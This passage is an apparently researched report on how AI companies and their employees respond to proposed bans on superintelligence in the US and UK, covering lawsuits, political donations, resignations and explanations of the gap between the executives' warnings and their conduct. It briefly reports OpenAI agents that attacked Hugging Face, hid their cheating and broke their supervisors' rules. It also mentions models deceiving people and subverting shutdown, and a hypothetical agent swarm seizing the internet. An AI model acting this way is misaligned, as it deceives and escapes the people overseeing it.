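Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors called "the corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk described as forced dissolution. The government would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that anyone built.

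### Would the ban cover AI that is already on sale?

The sponsors' wording changed between the announcement and the unveiling. The table sets both versions beside the definition in the October 2025 statement.

| | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Bill text, as reported from 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good must the system be? | It significantly outperforms humans | It matches or exceeds human performance, or "can easily be modified" to do so | It exceeds human performance |
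| At how much? | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Most domains or tasks |
| Compared with whom? | All humans | Humans, without saying which | Humans, without saying which |
| Is there another way to qualify? | No | It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | It could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

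The September summary was broad enough to cover products already on sale. Chatbots write software, translate and answer professional exam questions at least as well as most people, which is arguably a broad range of tasks. Weakness at other tasks would not have exempted them, because the summary did not require a system to be good at everything. The summary also covered models that fell slightly short, if a customer could easily improve them with software tools or a little more training.

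OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors published that summary. If the summary had been law, Greg Brockman would have come close to admitting a violation when he remarked on the arrival of the "AGI era", since AGI roughly matches human performance.

The later wording helps because it excludes systems that only match people. Stan describes the text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks", and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise reported that the system must exceed human ability. But whether a system qualifies still depends on which humans a court compares it with. A model could beat a typical adult at most mental tasks long before it beat the leading expert in each one. The 2025 statement avoided this problem with the words "all humans".

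Another provision could apply more widely. Casar told reporters that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to deceive humans, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify the system's own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign.

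The difference matters to the companies because some of their models can already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounted that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. If the ability to deceive is enough on its own for a model to be banned, the ban would cover many models now on the market. If it is only a warning sign, the department would investigate such models and could order the company to remove the dangerous ability.

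Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to ban. It's a good objection to the drafting, because a criminal law with a 20-year sentence should let a developer know beforehand whether a model is legal. It weakens the case for the policy less, since Sanders and Casar think today's most advanced models are already too dangerous to keep improving without a regulator.

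### How the companies answered it

Associated Press and Roll Call coverage of the unveiling included no comment from any of the five companies. The nearest thing to an industry reply was Casar's statement that some people, including some in the tech industry, had pushed back against a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

That objection follows from what Anthropic and others had already said about slowing down only if everyone did. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the American pause would not depend on one. A company that feared Chinese competition would therefore have to stop first and hope that a worldwide ban followed. Casar criticized the alternative, in which each company makes voluntary promises based on its own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry".

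The companies' other statements give some idea of how they might have answered.

| Company | Nearest public position | How it bears on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in September 2026 | Supports federal regulation; has not supported the ban |
| Anthropic | Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases, but in November called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" | Supports something like the new department; conflicts with the pause |
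| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body, with voluntary reviews at first | Much milder than a department that issues charters |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg warned in August against delaying American releases "even by a month" | Conflicts with the pause |
| xAI | Cappelletti listed Musk among the leaders at odds with President Trump over government oversight | No known view on the ban or the pause |

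Staying silent was also the easiest choice. Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Attacking it would have drawn attention to a popular cause for little benefit, and a company that praised it would have had to explain why it was still building what the bill would outlaw. Some of the companies' employees did endorse the bill.

Outside groups gave their opinions sooner than the developers. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). His statement should not be counted as the developers' answer. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of the technology, praised the sponsors but said it wanted a "more measured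 approach".

On the day Sanders unveiled his bill, tech chief executives were urging the United Nations to act on AI, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). An appeal to the UN fits the view that only an international agreement can work. It also requires much less of a company in the short run than a bill that would stop its next training run.

### OpenAI's promise of an automatic shutdown

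OpenAI did tell House Democrats that it was building one relevant safeguard, a way to shut down its AI systems automatically. Constantin (2026) reported this on 2 September in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, and the Spanish news agency Europa Press reported it the next day in *OpenAI trabaja en un sistema de apagado automático* (2026).

Casar has not been confirmed as one of the recipients. The disclosure also became public the day before he and Sanders announced their bill, so it was not a response to the bill.

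An automatic shutdown, if it worked, could still reduce one of the dangers the sponsors describe, because they gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a capability the new agency should require companies to remove. However, OpenAI would design the mechanism and decide what triggered it, whereas the bill would let the government decide whether the company could develop the model at all. Constantin contrasted OpenAI's plan with the EU's power, in force since August 2026, to order a model off the market.

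### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* calls the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns against the extinction risk from superintelligence, drafted it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats it and the Sanders–Casar bill as parts of one movement.

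The British definition covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. It makes no comparison with human performance, so a chatbot would not qualify just because it outperformed everyone at writing and mathematics. This avoids much of the American bill's trouble with products already on sale.

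But a system could also qualify without being superintelligent in the usual sense. A model that was very good at hacking but little else might be able to disable a government's networks. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating for cyberattacks that September, so this is not a remote possibility. A judge would have to decide how much disruption makes an authority "ineffective", and a developer would have to guess where the judge would set that threshold before training the model.

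Sobel's bill would also restrict precursors to superintelligence and create criminal offenses punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Of the five companies, Google DeepMind has the most at stake because its headquarters are in London. None of the five seems to have commented publicly on the bill. They had little reason to hurry, since a private member's bill of this kind very rarely becomes law without the government's support.

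### The lawsuit in San Francisco

Nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen then sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal, they asked a court in San Francisco to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models.

The plaintiffs cited the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If courts accept such warnings as evidence that a company knew of a danger and carried on, executives will have a legal reason to warn the public less. That would be bad for both supporters and opponents of a ban.

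The companies do not seem to have responded publicly in any detail. Defendants normally have several weeks to answer a complaint, so their silence as of early December is weak evidence about their defense. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, and the companies could argue that a catastrophe that has not happened has caused no such loss. The state's supreme court has let an organization sue over resources it diverted to fighting a harmful practice, which may help the nonprofits. The companies could also argue that the decision to halt a whole technology belongs to legislators.

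They now face lawsuits with opposing complaints, because the chatbot subscribers who sued in September accused four of the same companies of agreeing to slow down.

### Political money

The largest known donations were made before Congress or Parliament had a superintelligence ban to consider. The table lists the main ones up to February 2026, based on federal filings, the donors' announcements and reporting by the *New York Times*.

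| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | $25 million in 2025 | Leading the Future | One national framework for AI, in place of differing state laws |
| Meta | $65 million committed by February 2026 | Its own political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project | Electing state politicians who support the AI industry |
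| Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | Public First Action | Transparency rules and safeguards for the most advanced AI |

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its other main backer is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group said it raised $125 million in donations and commitments during 2025, more than six times what Anthropic gave to the other side.

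Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. The group spent money against Bores to get lighter rules, which suggests that it would almost certainly oppose a ban as well.

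Brockman gave the money personally, so it is not direct evidence of OpenAI's policy. He and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That group works on far more than AI, but Brockman told *Wired* that he saw his political giving as part of the mission to make the technology benefit humanity. His donations are hard to reconcile with his company's later request for mandatory federal rules, unless he expected those rules to replace stricter state rules.

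Anthropic's donation differs from the other two. It went to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more regulation and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes strong national standards. But Public First Action was not campaigning for a ban, and Anthropic did not donate for that purpose.

The companies also lobby Congress directly. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, including privacy and children's safety in Meta's case, so they don't show how much went toward AI rules. None of the five companies or their leaders is known to have donated money or paid for lobbying specifically to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

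## Do the companies' own employees support a ban?

A few employees support a ban. In September 2026, an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer publicly endorsed the American bill to ban superintelligence, and a few employees had already signed the October 2025 statement. Far more have asked for the means to slow AI development. Some of the most alarmed don't seem to have asked for a law, and no public survey shows what the rest of the staff think.

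### Before the October 2025 statement

A month before the superintelligence statement, three researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic gave their views on the AI race in remarks collected in Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. Leo Gao of OpenAI said it "seems really bad" to race to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it from killing everyone, and "I wish we could coordinate to not do that." Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "it would be better if nobody was building AGI", but said he didn't expect that to happen.

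Hubinger's wish goes further than the statement, because AGI is a lower threshold than superintelligence. But neither man asked governments to enforce anything. Someone who wishes everyone would stop could still oppose a law, for example because they think careless developers would evade it.

Jerry Tworek of OpenAI described a very different mood. He said that staff complained a lot, that "we all collectively believe AGI should have been built yesterday", and that they blamed the delay mostly on some simple mistake. He wasn't discussing a ban, and he seems to have been half joking about the company's culture. His "all" can't be literally true, since Gao worked there too.

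The Future of Life Institute found a few current employees among the October statement's signatories. There may have been more, since the institute could easily have missed people who signed without naming their employer.

Gao was blunter by July 2026, when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' request for tools to slow automated AI development. In a personal comment on the statement's website, he compared the point at which AI becomes good enough at building better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI models can do, wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock" even to him. He wanted "much, much better coordination". Both asked for more than the statement did, but neither asked for a ban.

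### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

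Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon had a different complaint about each employer. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he thought, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. On his account, understanding the danger gave Anthropic a reason to hurry rather than stop.

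Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. Stanciuc explains that he thought the work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to develop something this dangerous. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

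Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he called the decision to race at all irresponsible. He was not exposing misconduct. Someone who believes that a worse company would take Anthropic's place could accept all his facts and still think he was wrong to leave.

He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but said, "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Outsiders can't check private conversations, but his colleagues' replies make the claim easier to believe.

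Coxon called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. This temporary ban would be broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it would stop companies from improving models that are nowhere near superintelligent, but milder in that it would end. It is more like the pause called for in the 2023 letter than the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, though the bill's separate pause would do something similar.

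He also appealed to other researchers, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day.

### The equity he gave up and the equity he kept

Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before they can keep any of their stock, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Leaving when he did was a sacrifice, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan.

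Money is a poor explanation for what he said, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about the risk. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which was reportedly hoping for a valuation above $1 trillion, and that could give him a motive to criticize a competitor. But he criticized OpenAI too, and said its staff took the danger less seriously than Anthropic's did. A temporary ban on improving models would also probably reduce the value of his shares.

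Other researchers had left AI companies over safety before him. Fortune (2026) counted his departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement of this kind since 2023. Axios noted that the earlier researchers had worked for years before leaving and had presumably kept their stock.

### The replies

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon publicly within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

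However, Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. He kept his job and does not seem to have called for a ban. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. That worry supports a ban on superintelligence more than it supports a pause on models like today's.

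Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. This matters more to the argument over a ban than his percentage does, because if the person leading alignment science at a leading developer says there is no plan yet, the scientific consensus that the superintelligence statement requires is a long way off.

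Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also replied, saying he spoke only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align the systems. According to Common Dreams, he said developers continue anyway because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. Common Dreams reported that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also said Coxon was right.

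Marks's remark about seniority is one person's impression. If he is right, the most worried people are also the ones with the most power to stop development, which undercuts the idea that junior staff are frightened of something their bosses dismiss.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered requests for comment, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Anthropic later told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Seven months earlier, it had removed its promise to pause unilaterally from that policy.

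Anthropic's spokesperson also said it would be good for the world if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable way" of jointly pacing how companies "release powerful models". "Lawful" probably refers to antitrust law. More importantly, the statement is about releasing models, while Coxon objected to the companies building self-improving AI, which they can do without releasing anything.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied officially to Coxon. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a warning just before Coxon's resignation. Nolan reports that Pachocki called racing toward recursive self-improvement risky and favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

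### Employees who endorsed the American bill

Two weeks after Coxon resigned, some current employees backed a ban under their own names. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, "a number of current employees at AI companies" supported it, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune that quotes two of them.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Someone who expects superintelligence to turn out well could still accept this argument if they were unwilling to bet everyone's life on it.

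Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic. He said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", and that a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". That is a little milder than endorsing the bill's permanent ban.

Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. The story includes no such disclaimer from Cerón Uribe, but there is no reason to think he was speaking for OpenAI, which has not supported the ban. Neither man runs his company or decides what it trains.

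### How much support is there?

The table sorts the employees and former employees by what they asked for in these remarks.

| What they asked for | Who |
|---|---|
| A law against superintelligence | Cerón Uribe (OpenAI), Scholz (Google DeepMind) and other supporters of the bill; a few signatories of the October 2025 statement |
| A coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving models | Coxon (formerly OpenAI and Anthropic) |
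| Voluntary slowing and binding rules for every company | Pachocki (OpenAI) |
| Coordination to slow the race | Gao (OpenAI), among others |
| Tools that would make a slowdown possible | More than 1,300 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* by September 2026, including Gao and Pachocki |
| No particular policy, though they consider the danger real | Hubinger and Marks (Anthropic) |
| None; described impatience to build AGI | Tworek (OpenAI) |

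Far fewer employees have therefore publicly supported a ban than have supported the tools. But this comparison probably exaggerates the difference in opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so most signatories were agreeing with their employers, whereas Cerón Uribe and Scholz were asking Congress to outlaw something that their employers might want to build. A signatory could also privately favor a ban.

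Even so, nearly a quarter of the first people to sign *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity. Others may have worried about their careers, and endorsing a ban would have given them more reason to worry.

Pay gives employees another reason to keep quiet. Many hold stock that would lose much of its value if a ban passed, and they forfeit any unvested stock if they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. The company ended the practice after *Vox* exposed it.

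Self-selection can also make employees' support for a ban look stronger than it is, because people who feel strongly about a danger are more likely to sign statements and post about it than employees who are content with their company's plans. But self-selection also affects who works at these companies. Some of the strongest opponents of building superintelligence never apply, or leave, as Coxon did. A company's current staff could be mostly against a ban for that reason alone, which would be weak evidence of what people with the same expertise think elsewhere.

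Nobody seems to have published a survey of the five companies' employees about a ban. The closest surveys cover other groups or other questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That result doesn't separate support for slowing from support for stopping, which are quite different policies, and AI researchers are a much wider group than the staff of five companies.

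For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how to govern it. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were, which suggests that company researchers may take the danger more seriously. The sample is too small to show how common any view is among the companies' thousands of employees.

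Any of the companies could measure support for a ban among its own staff by anonymously polling 400 employees chosen at random. If nearly everyone answered honestly, the result would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Such a poll would be better evidence of staff opinion than a petition with three times as many names.

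## How do outsiders explain the gap between warnings and conduct?

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 warning about extinction, kept building more powerful AI and have not backed a ban. Outsiders offer five main explanations. Several could be true at once, even of the same person, but each gives reason to expect different behavior.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were true |
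|---|---|
| The leaders are sincere, but competition traps them | They express the same fears in private and support binding limits on every company |
| The warnings are marketing | They start once there is something to sell, and get louder before a share sale |
| The warnings are meant to bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals | The companies lobby for expensive rules that small developers must also follow |
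| The leaders now think the risk is lower | Their estimates fall, and they can say what evidence changed their minds |
| There is no contradiction | They explain how to reduce the risk while building, and ask for stronger measures as the danger gets closer |

### Trapped by competition

Max Tegmark gave the kindest explanation in 2025, when he said he empathized with chief executives who felt unable to stop. Dario Amodei made a similar point about his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. This fits Tegmark's explanation, since leaders who feel trapped should welcome a proposal to slow everyone down.

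*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon had described executives who were more frightened in private than in public, and that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

None of these leaders signed the statement from Tegmark's institute, which is the hardest fact for his explanation to account for. A ban that bound everyone would free them from the trap, as the earlier two-company example showed, and they would not have lost any computing power or customers by endorsing one. They may have doubted that China would comply, but a leader with that doubt could have asked for a ban that included China, and none seems to have done so.

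The companies also helped create the competitive pressure they face. Amodei conceded in November 2026 that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Karpf points out that Anthropic was then winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. The critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's decisions depend more on raising money and staying competitive than on its formal safety rules. If so, a law that restrained its rivals would remove only part of the pressure, because investors would still want growth.

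### Warnings as advertising

The simplest version of the marketing explanation is that the warnings help sell the product, because something capable of ending the world sounds very powerful and therefore worth buying. City AM reported that Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, wrote that some people feared for humanity's survival while others dismissed the warnings as "marketing hype" ahead of share sales. He thought governments should step in either way.

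Musk, Altman and Amodei all raised concerns about AI before they had a chatbot to sell, which counts against the explanation that the warnings are marketing. Musk was warning about AI in 2014, and Altman published a blog post about its threat to humanity in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety problems in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic.

If fear sold AI, the biggest technology companies should also have warned of extinction. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, and Microsoft both did extremely well without doing so. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that year that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

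A marketing motive should be strongest in the weeks before Anthropic's share sale, so those weeks are a better test. In early September, Anthropic reassured customers rather than frightening them, saying that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. OpenAI, which was further from a listing, warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work. Axios noted the contrast in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

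A week later, Evan Hubinger publicly admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Some people suspected a stunt. The State of AI replied that no underwriter wants such a headline before a share sale, and that companies "spend money suppressing it". Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown followed within days, so the timing is mixed evidence on whether the admission was a stunt, but a company that wanted only to look powerful had easier ways to do it.

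A stronger version of the marketing explanation is that companies promote themselves by appearing safe, rather than by making their technology sound dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She also thought Anthropic's policies had focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors by today's chatbots.

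Amodei has more or less confirmed that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire. When people join because of one of the company's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes competitors adopt the practice too. This hiring advantage doesn't make Anthropic insincere, but it does give it a reason to present itself as the careful company whether or not it is careful enough.

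### Rules that would hurt smaller rivals

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted government rules so strict that only it could easily comply, which would shut out startups and freely downloadable models. Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys".

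*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes Amodei's reply to Sacks in a long post on X in August 2026. Amodei said Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed the frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most advanced models.

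These exemptions are publicly verifiable and are good evidence against Sacks's version. But an exemption for small companies ends when they grow large enough to threaten the leaders, and limiting how fast every frontier developer can advance might suit Anthropic, which is already ahead.

Sacks's explanation does not fit how the rest of the industry has behaved. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, although it applied only to the most expensive models. Altman asked for licenses in 2023, but by 2025 he opposed requiring government approval. If he had wanted licenses to keep competitors out, he gave up on them while the competition was getting stronger. Companies that wanted protective rules would still have good reason to avoid a ban on superintelligence, because it would hurt the largest developers most.

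A leaked bill is better evidence of self-interest. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that one said they were "viscerally angry". Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

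Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic promised to revise the bill. The draft does suggest that Anthropic was willing to protect itself from regulators, whereas Sacks had accused it of protecting itself from startups.

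Kahn also sensibly points out that a rule that helps Anthropic could still be a good rule. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but the public is still better off with the rules, and San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

### A lower estimate of the risk

Altman best fits this explanation. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction-risk statement, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He may have changed his mind honestly, since hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe and it mostly did what they asked.

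Some outsiders think the risk was always low. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, a ban would be unnecessary. But his argument can explain the leaders' conduct only if they agree with him, and Altman has said he is almost certain that OpenAI will build superintelligence.

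A later change of mind cannot explain why the leaders signed the warning in the same month that they were building more powerful models. Altman's tone did soften while OpenAI was raising enormous sums, but he does not seem to have named a technical result that made him more optimistic. Outsiders therefore have a hard time telling whether he sincerely changed his mind or did so because it was convenient.

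Amodei has become more worried. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### No contradiction

Amodei himself makes the best case that the warnings and the conduct don't conflict. In his November essay, he argued that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models and on how governments regulate them. He rejected the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. Someone who believes this can warn of extinction and keep building without contradicting themselves. Signatories of the extinction-risk statement called for reducing the risk, and a ban is only one way to do that.

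He also wrote in his September essay that he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's reason for changing his mind is coherent, but it also strengthens the case for a temporary ban, which would provide extra time. He objects that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

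Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was founded on the belief that it could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Judging a ban requires a different comparison, between the risk with Anthropic and the risk under a ban. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% without Anthropic, 10% with it, and 4% under a ban that works. Anthropic would be making the world safer, but its leaders should still prefer the ban. Amodei would dispute the last number, because he doesn't think a ban would work. He needs to argue for that separately, since Anthropic's good influence on other companies doesn't show that a ban would fail.

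### Amodei's requests and his timeline

In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Shakeel Hashim argued that Amodei's policy requests were less urgent than his warnings implied they should be. In January 2026 Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the catastrophes AI might cause. He expected powerful AI in perhaps one or two years, but wanted to start with laws requiring companies to be transparent and add binding rules once there was more evidence.

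Hashim pointed out that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly mild transparency law, until September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so he saw little reason to expect binding rules within a year. He thought Amodei wanted Anthropic to seem reasonable, and warned that such timid proposals made it "all too easy" to dismiss Amodei's fears as hype.

Not everyone found the proposals weak. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei also reasonably worried that premature rules would become "safety theater". But Hashim was right about the dates, because a plan that needs several years of legislation is a poor answer to a danger that may be a year away.

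Amodei later conceded much of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", although they had "felt like all that was possible". He now wanted independent testers to check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. He accepted that AI might soon need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

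By November he was asking for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His requests had become much stronger within a year, as one would expect if he meant what he said, but they mostly followed events. In January he already expected the dangers to arrive soon, and he could have asked for the stronger rules then, even if Congress was likely to refuse.

In his August post on X, Amodei also defended how Anthropic talks about risk, but against the opposite complaint. The investor Gavin Baker had blamed him for turning the public against AI and wanted him to be more positive. Amodei replied that the public's hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Warnings were not the main cause, he said, and "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not fix it. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, such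 as curing cancer.

Amodei was probably right that warnings were not the main cause. Lichtenberg cites polling in which 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise electricity rates, a concern unrelated to extinction. Baker's complaint also counts against the marketing explanation, because Baker invests in technology companies and evidently thought the warnings were bad for business. But his post does not answer Hashim, who had no objection to frightening warnings and wanted policies to match them.

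### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The same nonprofit had organized the extinction-risk statement that Amodei signed in 2023.

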